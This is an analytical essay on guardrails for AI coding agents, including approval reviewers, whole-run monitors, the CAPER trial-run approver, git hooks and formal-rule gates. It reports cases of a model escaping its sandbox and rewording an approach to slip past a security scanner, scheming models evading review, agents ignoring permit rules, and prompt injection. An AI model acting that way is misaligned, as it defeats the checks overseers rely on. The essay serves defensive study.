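When Auto-review denies a request, it gives the agent its reason. Codex adds an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround, and to stop and ask the user unless there is a much safer way to continue. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, in line with the four out of seven in the snapshot. The reason matters because an agent learns from an ordinary sandbox error only that something failed, and will often try again in another way.

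Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews. Claude Code also stops after three in a row, but its other limit is 20 denials in a session, so occasional false blocks alone will stop a long enough session. Codex's second limit counts only recent denials, which suits long runs better. If 1% of requests were denied at random, the chance that any given three in a row would all be denied is one in a million. The denials that cause a halt therefore almost always share a cause, such as an agent that keeps pursuing the same forbidden result or a policy that keeps blocking the same harmless command.

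Users who disagree with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. Auto-review checks the retry too, taking the user's approval into account, but can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. If a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe.

OpenAI tracks how often the agent makes requests, how many Auto-review approves and denies, how much delay it adds, how often users override it, and which commands it often flags. Delay matters because it affects every request. If each review took five seconds, 720 reviews would add an hour, while three two-minute interruptions would add six minutes. An hour of an agent's time usually costs much less than an hour of a person's, but if a user is waiting for the result, the reviews take an hour of their time too.

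### Harm inside the sandbox

Auto-review reviews only requests to cross the boundary, so it never examines the other 93% of actions in the snapshot. Codex can therefore delete a week of work from the project folder without a review, even if the user has no other copy. Keeping a saved copy of the folder would make the work recoverable.

The sandbox limits what Codex's commands can do directly, but not what other programs later do with the files those commands leave behind. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that puts malicious code into a package in the project folder. If the user's editor later runs that package, the code runs outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. OpenAI relies partly on the model's training to prevent this.

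Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review isn't meant to stop scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its goals. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do everything inside the sandbox. They recommend other monitoring too, including reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

### What happened on long runs

Some harm is also hard to find by reviewing one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit of the sandbox, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking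 for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on the company's internal chat. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub. The model followed those instructions instead and spent about an hour finding a way out of the sandbox to publish. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen and used the result. The model caused harm without any hostile intent, since it was following the benchmark's instructions.

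In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem but tried to get other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it changed its approach so the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It explained this openly, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the result.

OpenAI paused its internal use of the model after incidents like these and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models tended to lose track of their instructions over long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and built a monitor that reads the whole run.

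### Monitoring whole runs

The monitor checks the run in progress for signs that the model is getting around a safety limit or a restriction set by the user. If it finds them, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

Reading the whole run helps because several weak signs can add up to a strong one. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and each of three steps is five times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one. After any one of these steps, the probability that the run is harmful is about 0.5%. After all three, if they are independent, it is about 11%. Auto-review reads a transcript, so it can take some of this history into account, but it runs only when the agent makes a request, and then it judges that one action.

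To test the monitor and the other new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The result is encouraging but hard to assess without numbers. The model also didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way in the replays, and OpenAI graded the misses itself. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. It did no damage because it happened to time out, which doesn't show that the attempt was minor.

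OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. How reassuring this is depends on how much the model was used. For example, if it completed 300 runs without a serious incident, the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as about 1%.

OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitor paused a run or how many of the pauses were justified. It says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. The replay couldn't measure false alarms because it used only situations in which the model had already misbehaved. Measuring them would require a separate test on ordinary long runs.

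Even rare false alarms could be a problem on such long runs. If a monitor checked a run every ten minutes for a day and each check had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false pause would be about 51%. To keep it to 5%, each check could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.04%. (Like the earlier estimate for false blocks, this assumes independence, and a monitor that rereads much the same material would probably repeat its verdict.)

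A false pause also wastes more time than a false denial by Auto-review, because the agent can't retry and has to wait for a person. If the alarm comes at night, the wait may be ten hours. If those 600 minutes are valued at the same rate as the user's own time, and the harm would take 1,000 minutes to repair, a pause is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 600/1,600, or 37.5%. The threshold was 0.2% for a false block that wastes two minutes. An agent's idle time is usually worth less than a person's, so the real threshold for a pause is probably between the two. The monitor could also reduce the lost time by pausing only the suspicious part of the work while the agent continues the rest.

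## Judging a command by its effects: the CAPER experiment

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove a project's build files and compile it again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile defines what `clean` does. It might delete only the `build/` folder, which the second half of the command recreates, or it might delete the source code and the git history. A guardrail that reads only the request and the command can't distinguish these cases, because both are the same in each.

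Claude Code's classifier doesn't read the Makefile, and Codex's reviewer wouldn't examine the command, because deleting source files inside the project doesn't cross the sandbox boundary. Researchers at Singapore Management University built a guardrail for such cases, called CAPER, and tested it in *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026). CAPER runs the command, records its effects, and then decides whether to keep them.

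In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the general reason for checking effects: a check can't reliably distinguish a harmful run from a harmless one if it receives the same information about both. Making the check stricter doesn't help. If it blocks such commands with probability *q*, it misses a share 1 − *q* of the harmful ones and blocks a share *q* of the harmless ones, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

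Different commands can also have the same effect. A filter that blocks `rm` won't stop a Python script that deletes the same file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 problem reports, and in 52 of them a filter had checked the text of a command when the harm came from its effects.

### A trial run before the verdict

The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access. When the agent proposes a shell command, CAPER takes a snapshot of the container and runs the command there. A tracing tool records the files the command opens and changes, the programs it starts and the connections it attempts. CAPER holds back the command's output, so the agent can't act on it yet.

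CAPER then reduces the trace to a short report. On SABER, one of the two test sets, the median trace was 62.5 KB and the median report was 0.9 KB. The traces mostly recorded routine activity, such as loading shared libraries. The report lists lasting file changes, connection attempts, output and reads of secrets. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. If a program reads a file and then sends or prints something, the report links the two, since what it sent or printed may include the file's contents. The report also shows how much CAPER left out.

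A separate language model, the approver, receives the report, the command, the user's task and the conversation. It considers whether the effects fall within the task, and whether the command has set up something harmful to run later, such as at the next build. It is also instructed not to obey text in the report, and not to treat a lack of visible effects as proof of safety.

If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output without running the command again. If the approver blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

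In one test, the agent ran a script called `check-deps.py`, whose name suggests a harmless check of the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read the project's `.env` file, which holds passwords, and had tried to contact three outside addresses. The approver blocked it. In another test, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled program, which also replaced the source file `src/app.js` with a comment. CAPER restored the file, and the agent finished the deployment by copying the files itself.

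### Two benchmarks and a set of safe twins

The first benchmark, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), tests many kinds of harm in 716 small software projects where an ordinary request can go wrong. In some, an attacker has planted instructions in a file. Others contain no attacker, but the agent might take a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database to fix one table. In the rest, a warning in the project shows that the request itself is unsafe, for example because the database is in production. The CAPER researchers used the 682 tasks that need only a shell.

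The researchers used fixed rules and a language model to judge whether each SABER run caused harm. The rules sometimes flagged harmless commands, such as a text search for the word "scp", which they counted as a file transfer. The researchers corrected the rules after examining their own results, so the correction might have favoured CAPER. But CAPER also had the lowest harm rate under the original rules, at 9.0%, compared with 16.0% to 23.4% for the other guardrails.

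The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, tests whether a guardrail can find harm hidden inside a tool. It builds on 13 projects written to test YoloFS, the experimental filesystem in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In each of 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code is in a readable script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program whose source is missing.

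Each dangerous task has a harmless twin that differs only in the code that does the harm. The request, the command and all the other files are the same. If a guardrail blocks the tool in the twin, the block is always a false alarm, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether it was reasonable. Comparing the guardrail's decisions on the two tasks also shows whether it detects the harm or only reacts to how the command looks.

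CAPER's twins test the guardrail. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also gives each dangerous task a harmless version, but uses it to check that the agent is capable of the work, because an agent that can't install a package can't install a malicious one either.

### Results against six other systems

The researchers compared CAPER with six existing systems, using GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent model throughout. CARE checks commands against fixed rules and passes doubtful ones to a language model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are language models trained to classify risky text or actions. YoloFS lets every command run and shows the agent what changed. The sixth system is Claude Code's auto mode.

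| | SABER: harmful outcomes | YoloFS-Ext: harmful outcomes | YoloFS-Ext: harmful command blocked | YoloFS-Ext: safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – | – |
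| Auto mode, substitute classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The five systems that judge text blocked harmful commands and their safe counterparts at almost exactly the same rate, as Chen and colleagues' argument implies. CAPER was 86 times as likely to block the harmful command as the safe one.

Each system ran each task only once, so small differences mean little. For example, Qwen3Guard blocked nothing on YoloFS-Ext, so its run was equivalent to having no guardrail, yet its harm rate was four percentage points lower than that of the run without one. CAPER's lead is much too large to be due to this kind of variation. However, its 1.0% false-block rate comes from a single false block among 102 twins, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 5.3%.

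TS-Guard did worse than no guardrail on YoloFS-Ext, where it blocked 39% of all commands but rarely the harmful one. It may have blocked the commands the agent would have used to inspect the tool before running it, though the researchers don't test this explanation.

The researchers tested auto mode by running the official Claude Code program with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier. Anthropic uses its own Claude models, so the scores for auto mode aren't those of its product. Another model might be stricter or more lenient, but it would still have to judge the tool without reading its code unless the code appeared in the agent's commands.

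This version of auto mode is a useful comparison because it used the same model as CAPER's approver. When the researchers replaced the classifier with CAPER inside Claude Code, the share of YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, the share fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

### Whether strictness causes false blocks

A team whose guardrail blocks too much will naturally consider making it more lenient. CAPER's ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes, suggests that the guardrail may instead lack information. The researchers kept the same approver model and instructions and changed only what it received:

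| Approver receives | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Adding the full dialogue reduced harm but increased false blocks, as one would expect if the approver had simply become more likely to block any command. Adding the observed effects reduced both harm and false blocks. The number of blocked twins fell from 63 to one, although nobody had told the approver to be more lenient.

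When the approver saw only the command, it blocked every twin that ran a bare script or compiled program, such as `./run.sh`, but none of the twins that hid the same operations behind a chain of scripts started with `make go`. The tools did the same work, so the approver was judging how the commands looked. When the researchers gave the same model all of a tool's code and every file change, it classified every dangerous task and every twin correctly, three times each.

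Predictions didn't have the same benefit. To make them, a model read the command and up to three levels of the scripts it referred to, then described what would probably happen. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including all the compiled programs, whose code the model couldn't read. It also blocked 46% of the twins that were readable scripts. The researchers think that predictions leave the approver uncertain, and that it tends to block commands when it is uncertain.

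Surprisingly, the approver did slightly better without the dialogue, as the last row of the table shows. On YoloFS-Ext it hardly needs to know what the user wants, because destroying the hidden target file is always wrong. The dialogue may even have made the harmful command look authorised, because the user had asked the agent to run the tool. In ordinary work, the approver needs to see the user's request to tell whether the user wants a deletion.

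The evidence also has to be detailed enough. When the report left out the changed lines and showed only that a file's size had changed, harmful outcomes rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, with all of the increase coming from overwritten files. The approver's ability matters too. Showing a weaker model the observed effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised harm from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The calculation used earlier shows why better evidence helps. Suppose one such command in 1,000 is harmful and the guardrail should block when the chance of harm exceeds 0.2%. If it has no way to distinguish them, each command has a 0.1% chance of harm, so it should allow them all, including the harmful ones. With CAPER's error rates, a command that the approver flags has about an 8% chance of being harmful, and one that it passes has about a 0.02% chance. The guardrail can then block flagged commands and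 allow the rest. Most of its blocks would still be false, but they would affect only about 1% of harmless commands.

### Leaving the agent to undo the damage

YoloFS also observes effects, but it leaves the decision to the agent that proposed the command. After each command, the agent receives a list of changed files and can return to an earlier snapshot. On YoloFS-Ext, the agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

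*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that, in its own test, Claude noticed a deployment script had deleted the source folder but considered this normal for a deployment. Claude also accepted an installer that had overwritten the project's settings. An agent that has just chosen a command has a ready explanation for whatever the command did. A separate approver isn't committed to that choice, though it can still make the same mistake.

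Agents are also poor at noticing harm without a list of changes. In 68% of the problem reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Hu and colleagues found that even the best models in their study recognised the danger in fewer than one in ten harmful runs after the damage was done.

Undoing a command also tended to leave the task unfinished. The agent safely completed 22.5% of the dangerous tasks with YoloFS and 60.8% with CAPER. CAPER's explanation probably helps, because the agent learns which part of the command was unacceptable and is prompted to find a safer way to do the rest.

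The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS, which normally keeps all changes provisional until a person has reviewed them. The researchers scored the files as they stood before that review, so some of the 35.3% might never have become permanent. In the original test, Claude undid the damage itself in eight of 11 tasks, and the user could still have rejected the changes in the other three. The researchers' version also left out the prompts that YoloFS shows before a command reads a sensitive file. Those prompts might have prevented some leaks on SABER.

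### How often CAPER interrupts

On SABER, CAPER blocked 23.7% of all commands, about two per task, which is far more than its 1.0% false-block rate might suggest. It blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. Without a guardrail, only 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, so many of CAPER's blocks probably stopped commands that wouldn't have caused the harm SABER tests for. SABER has no safe twins, so the number of false blocks is unknown.

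Some of these blocks may have been sensible precautions, since every SABER task contains a real hazard. But the blocks also seem to have prevented useful work. The agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with CAPER, compared with 57.4% without a guardrail. It safely refused or paused in 19.1% with CAPER and 9.1% without. The share of runs that were harmless but neither finished the task nor stopped for a good reason rose from about 14% without a guardrail to about 26% with CAPER.

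Even on YoloFS-Ext, the 1.0% includes only blocks of the command that runs the tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks. Only 102 of the 204 are dangerous, so at least five of the safe twins also had a command blocked. A team would have to test CAPER on ordinary projects with no planted hazards to learn how often it would interrupt their work.

The harm rates are also hard to compare between the two studies. Hu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, their safest model, caused harm in 54.7% of SABER runs, while GLM-5.3-Flash without approval caused harm in only 19.7% of runs in the CAPER experiment. But Hu and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent neither completed the task nor caused harm, and the CAPER researchers include them. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the only model both teams tested, the rate was 79.6% in Hu and colleagues' study and 52.7% in the CAPER experiment.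 The excluded runs account for about 11 points of that gap, and the corrected rules and different selection of tasks probably account for some of the rest.

### The cost of a trial run

The trial run adds about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. The approver takes a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, compared with 3.3 seconds without the effects report. Observing the effects therefore adds little delay to a guardrail that already consults a language model. Together, the trial runs and the approver's decisions would delay an agent that runs 200 commands by roughly 12 minutes.

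On SABER, the agent and approver together cost 1.9 cents per task, about 70% of which was for the approver. Faster snapshots would reduce only the smaller part of the delay. *DeltaBox* (2026), for example, describes a sandbox that saves and restores its state in milliseconds, but the approver would still add three seconds.

### Effects a trial run can't settle

Like the snapshots discussed earlier, CAPER's rollback can't undo anything outside the container, so the researchers blocked the network in their tests. In ordinary work, the agent may need the network to install a package or deploy a website. They suggest allowing trusted package sites, since a rollback can remove whatever the agent downloads. They also suggest sending other requests to a recorder that returns placeholder answers, which would show the approver what the command tried to send, but not what the real service would have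 done with it.

Cordon holds back outgoing messages and requests until it has checked the whole task. This can reveal harm that no single command shows, such as an agent that summarises a log containing a password and then posts the summary to a chat channel. Chen and colleagues report that Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in their test before the harm took effect, compared with 14 for methods adapted from existing defences. But an agent can't always continue while a message is on hold, because its next step may depend on the reply.

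A single run may also not show what a program will do later. CAPER keeps the result of the run it examined, so an allowed command can't do something different when its changes become permanent. But the same program may behave differently the next day, or once it detects that it is no longer in a trial. An attacker could also split the harm across several innocent-looking commands, or plant text in a file to mislead the approver. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER. CAPER also reviews only shell commands, so a harmful edit made directly to a settings file would bypass the trial run.

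A command is hardest to judge when its effect is clear but it's uncertain whether the user wanted it. The researchers removed 39 candidate tasks from YoloFS-Ext in which the tool copied files and then deleted the originals, because the user had asked for the files to be moved. Removing them makes the false-block rate easier to interpret, but it leaves out the kind of ambiguity that caused trouble for auto mode in Ji and colleagues' test. A trial run can show that a command cancelled `job-dev-4812-s`, but not whether the user wanted that job cancelled.

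SABER's results fit this explanation. CAPER reduced harm from code tampering to 2.6%, compared with 17.5% for auto mode with the substitute classifier, and harm from information leaks to 4.3%, compared with 18.5%. For data destruction, where much depends on what the user meant to keep, the rates were 14.3% for CAPER and 13.0% for auto mode. Each category has about 60 to 130 tasks, so the pattern is only suggestive.

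If someone can specify the right outcome in advance, a guardrail can compare a command's effects with that outcome instead of inferring what the user wanted. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested this approach on 12 business tasks. The check kept every correct run and rejected the wrong outcome in all 39 combinations of a task and a deliberate fault. Specifying the outcome is practical for a routine change to a customer's record, but much harder for a request such as "clean up the repo", where the user may not know which files should remain until the agent has looked at them.

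## Hand-written hooks: a permit gate that blocked the repair

A program can check some rules without inferring what the user wants. If a team never lets agents push code straight to its main branch, the version it releases from, a developer can write a hook that checks each command against that rule. The hook is ordinary code, so it doesn't need a language model and gives the same answer every time. But it enforces only the rule its author wrote, which may not match what the author meant to prevent.

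### What a hook receives and returns

The data that Claude Code passes to a hook includes the name of the tool, the text of the proposed command and the current folder. The hook can then print a decision to allow the command, deny it with a reason for the agent, or ask the user. (A fourth option, "defer", pauses an unattended run until another program supplies an answer.)

Crosley points out in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that hooks run before Claude Code checks its permission mode, so a hook's denial holds even in bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts. A hook's approval is weaker, because it can't override a deny rule in the settings.

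A hook can also respond with its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Code 2 blocks the command, and code 0 means the hook finished normally. Claude Code treats any other code as a fault in the hook, and by default the command can still run. Programs usually return 1 to report a failure, so a hook that follows this convention and prints no decision never blocks anything.

A hook fails closed if its author sets `onFailure` to `block`. To test this setting, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to run a harmless command such as `ls` while the hook's script is missing. Claude Code should block the command.

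Codex uses a very similar format, but in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*, it didn't support the "ask" decision. If a hook returned it, Codex reported an error and ran the command anyway. A hook that asks the user about risky commands in Claude Code would therefore have let them through in Codex. Codex also skips a new or edited hook until the user has reviewed it, and OpenAI warns that the agent can often do the same work through a tool that the hook doesn't cover. The feature is still changing. *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two kinds of hook that Codex added in August.

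### Searching text and parsing commands

Suppose a developer enforces the main-branch rule by blocking any command that contains both `git push` and `main`. The agent repairs a menu and proposes `git commit -m "Fix main menu" && git push origin menu-fix`. The command saves the work with a short description and pushes it to a separate branch, as the team wants. The hook blocks it because the description contains "main".

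The Claude Code hooks documented in the-cloud-clock-work's *Pillar 2* avoid this mistake. Their branch guard removes quoted commit messages and embedded blocks of text before it searches for "main" or "master". Adding this step to the developer's rule would prevent the false block above, but the rule would still block a push to a branch called `fix-main-menu`. To avoid that too, the hook has to split the line into separate commands, find the one that runs `git push`, and check whether its destination is exactly `main`.

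| Command | Correct verdict | Text search | Search without the message | Parsed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git commit -m "Fix main menu" && git push origin menu-fix` | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |
| `git push origin fix-main-menu` | Allow | Block | Block | Allow |
| `git push origin main` | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| `git push`, with `main` as the current branch | Block | Allow | Allow | Block, if the hook looks up the branch |

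Parsing removes two false blocks and a miss, but it still can't catch a push from inside a Python script. The published guard therefore allows ordinary pushes and relies on GitHub, which can refuse changes to a protected branch however they arrive. The guard blocks force-pushes, new release tags, and merges and resets that involve the main branch. When it blocks a tag, its message gives the command that starts the team's release process instead.

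### Meiklejohn's permit gate

A hook can parse its input correctly and still check the wrong thing. Meiklejohn (2026) describes how this happened to him in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*. He was using Claude to build Zabriskie, an app for chatting with friends during live concerts. After a bug, Claude would save a rule against it, ignore the rule and cause the bug again. Meiklejohn wanted a check that would slow the agents down and couldn't be ignored.

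He built the Caucus Permit Gate, which required every pull request to include a permit, a file that stated the scope and risk of the change and pointed to a second file with evidence, such as passing tests. Continuous integration (CI), the automatic checks that run on each pull request, rejected any without a valid permit. The gate therefore examined finished changes rather than individual tool calls.

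The CI check caught missing permits, but agents kept submitting changes without them, in one case after reading and acknowledging the rule. Meiklejohn therefore added a git hook that checked for a permit before each push. Someone had to install the hook separately in every copy of the repository, and an agent rushing to open a pull request had no reason to do that. When the hook ran, it checked the files in the working folder instead of the files being pushed, so a permit could pass the hook and then fail in CI.

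Later fixes caused new faults. The hook regenerated the evidence file before each push, and a new check refused any push while the folder contained uncommitted changes. Regenerating the file created an uncommitted change, so the check blocked every push, including those from the agent that had just installed it. Meiklejohn counts ten rounds of repairs in three weeks. Claude wrote most of the repairs, and Meiklejohn says he approved them because they felt like progress.

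Then an agent added an animation of bursting hearts for users' favourite chat comments. Its pull request had a valid permit and passing tests, but the new code crashed nearly every page of the app as soon as the page finished loading. The tests had checked the page only while it was loading, when it correctly displayed a spinner.

On 14 April 2026, during a concert by the band Goose, every page of the app was blank. The normal repair was a pull request restoring the old code, but it had to pass the permit gate and the rest of CI, and Meiklejohn didn't think he could wait ten minutes. He bypassed the gate by rolling back three releases directly at Railway, which hosts the app. He later corrected the animation code and changed the tests to fail on any uncaught page error.

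In the title, Meiklejohn blames the outage on a gate that agents could opt out of, but the agent that broke the app had followed the rules. Making the gate compulsory would have dealt with the missing permits. (Administrators can do this in Claude Code by installing hooks that users can't switch off.) It wouldn't have prevented the outage, because an agent can file the same paperwork for broken code as for working code. Requiring more paperwork would have blocked more changes, whether or not they were broken. The new test helps because it distinguishes broken pages from working ones.

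### A way through in an emergency

The gate treated the rollback like new code, although the rollback only restored versions that had already run in production. Meiklejohn doesn't report adding a faster route for such repairs, so the next one may have to bypass the gate too.

An outage also raises the threshold for blocking, which was a 0.2% chance of harm in the earlier example. Suppose that 300 people are waiting for a blank app to work again and that a false block adds ten minutes, wasting 3,000 minutes in total. If those minutes count the same as a developer's and a harmful action still wastes 1,000, the threshold becomes 3,000/4,000, or 75%. Few rollbacks are that likely to do harm, though one can if the database has changed since the old version ran.

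An emergency override could cover only rollbacks to an earlier release and record who used it and why, so the team could review the change the next day. Without a record, people may start using the override for ordinary work, and the team wouldn't know how often the gate gets in the way. The agent also shouldn't be able to use the override. In the published hook set, for example, the password scanner skips any line with the comment `# nosecret`, which an agent could add to get its own command through.

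### A hook that broke without blocking anything

Meiklejohn noticed his gate's faults because they stopped his work. A hook that fails to block when it should can go unnoticed for much longer, as the software developer Rajiv reported in August 2026 in *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug*. He describes a hook that scanned each commit for passwords and confidential text, using search patterns from a helper program. The helper needed a piece of software that was missing from some of the three Python installations on his computer, so whether it worked depended on which installation a session used.

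When the helper failed, it returned nothing. The hook treated this as an empty list of patterns, so it had nothing to search for and let the commit through. It printed a warning about the missing software, but the warning scrolled past. The hook worked in Rajiv's normal sessions, so he had no reason to suspect it, and he learned the extent of the failure only from a later audit.

Claude Code's `onFailure` setting wouldn't have caught this fault. It applies when a hook can't start, times out, returns an error code or prints invalid output, but this hook finished normally with code 0. Only the hook's author could make it report to other software whether it had found nothing or had been unable to check.

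Rajiv rewrote the helper to print a success marker along with its patterns, and the hook now blocks the commit if the marker is missing. The new helper needs only software that comes with Python, and he confirmed that it produces identical patterns under all three installations. He also wrote a health check, which he calls a "doctor". It verifies the settings, tests every pattern and confirms that git runs the hook. The doctor runs at installation and at the start of each working day, so a silent failure should last a day at most.

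While Rajiv was rebuilding the hook, it blocked two of his own commits because they contained the kinds of text it searches for. Instead of skipping the hook with Git's `--no-verify` flag, he added a narrow exception to its settings, where the exception's history stays on record. The hook allows no exceptions for passwords. He argues that every false block makes people more likely to skip the hook next time, so a guardrail's false-block rate matters as much for security as its miss rate.

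### Choosing whether to fail open or closed

Whether a broken guardrail should block depends on how soon someone would notice the fault and how long the block would last. Rajiv thinks it should always block, which is right for his scanner, because a blocked commit delays work by minutes and a leaked password can ruin a reputation.

The earlier figures were one harmful action in 1,000 and 1,000 minutes to repair each harm. If a working hook would have caught all the harm, each unchecked action adds an expected loss of one minute. When a developer is present and can repair the hook in 30 minutes, failing closed loses less time if more than 30 actions would otherwise go unchecked. Rajiv's hook could have missed far more than that. If the hook breaks at night and the agent would wait ten hours for help, failing open loses less time for a run of 200 actions, because the expected loss is 200 minutes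 and the wait is 600. But if each harm would take 10,000 minutes to repair, the expected loss from failing open rises to 2,000 minutes, and the hook should fail closed even at night.

A health check makes failing open less risky because it limits how many actions go unchecked. Failing closed also needs a way to repair the hook while it is blocking actions. Meiklejohn's deadlock blocked every push, including the push normally needed to fix the hook.

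### LEANGUARD and the price of a denial

Both developers describe single projects. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of strict rules in a controlled test. In *LEANGUARD*, they tested a guardrail that checks every tool call against formal rules written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A call runs only if a rule permits it, every requirement that applies to it holds, no ban applies, and the check finishes without an error.

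In the tests, simulated customers asked an agent for help with shop orders, flights or phone service. Before an exchange, for example, the rules require that the customer owns the order, that the agent has looked up its status, and that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. LEANGUARD takes these facts from the company's database and its own record of events. If an attacker plants a note that the customer has agreed, LEANGUARD doesn't count it as evidence.

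Sankar and colleagues ran 278 tasks on each of five Qwen models, once without a guardrail, once with denials that said only that the call hadn't run, and once with denials that also gave the broken rule and a hint. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed:

| Model | No guardrail | Bare denials | Denials with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
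| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7 | 75.9 | 71.2 |
| All models | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

Denials without reasons reduced task success significantly (*p* = 0.007). When denials included reasons, success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which wasn't a significant drop (*p* = 0.21). That doesn't show that the guardrail had no effect on task success, because the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4.6 percentage points to a gain of about 1. The difference between the two kinds of denial could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

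The agents' later behavior is better evidence for giving reasons. When denials came with reasons, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 because agents repeated forbidden calls less often. Agents later met the missing requirement and properly carried out 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5% with bare denials (*p* = 0.02). Task success was higher with reasons for four of the five models. The largest model did worse, but in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare denials, its run with reasons had no denials, so the reasons can't have caused those failures.

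The unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls in 28 of 1,390 runs. That count is too low because Sankar and colleagues couldn't check afterwards whether customers had agreed to the unguarded actions. With LEANGUARD, the agents carried out no forbidden calls, because the same rules decided what ran and what counted as forbidden. They completed about 53 fewer tasks with bare denials and about 25 fewer when denials came with reasons. Whether preventing the forbidden calls justifies that loss depends on how harmful the calls were.

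Nearly all the loss came from the shop tasks, where success fell by 7.9 percentage points when the gate gave reasons for its blocks. Flights and phone service improved slightly. Part of the loss may come from a shop rule that let an agent modify each order only once. This rule was stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls. Because the gate failed closed, a fault in how the software handled prices also stopped 72 calls that had broken no rule.

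### What the formal rules couldn't cover

In a second test, on prompt injection, the rules let the agent read records but not change them. The success rate of attacks in which the user gave the malicious instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In travel, finance and legal work, the agent completed no harmless tasks, because tasks such as booking a trip or placing a trade require changing records. In phone service, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, success on them stayed at about 75%, while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

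LEANGUARD also stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. Nearly half were general shell commands, which make up most of what a coding agent runs. A team applying rules this strict to a coding agent would probably have to replace the shell with narrower tools or block a lot of ordinary work.

Some harm doesn't involve a tool call. LEANGUARD allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. Lean's proofs can't prevent this kind of harm or correct a badly chosen rule. They only show that the software applies the rules as written, so a proved version of Meiklejohn's gate would have accepted the same broken code.

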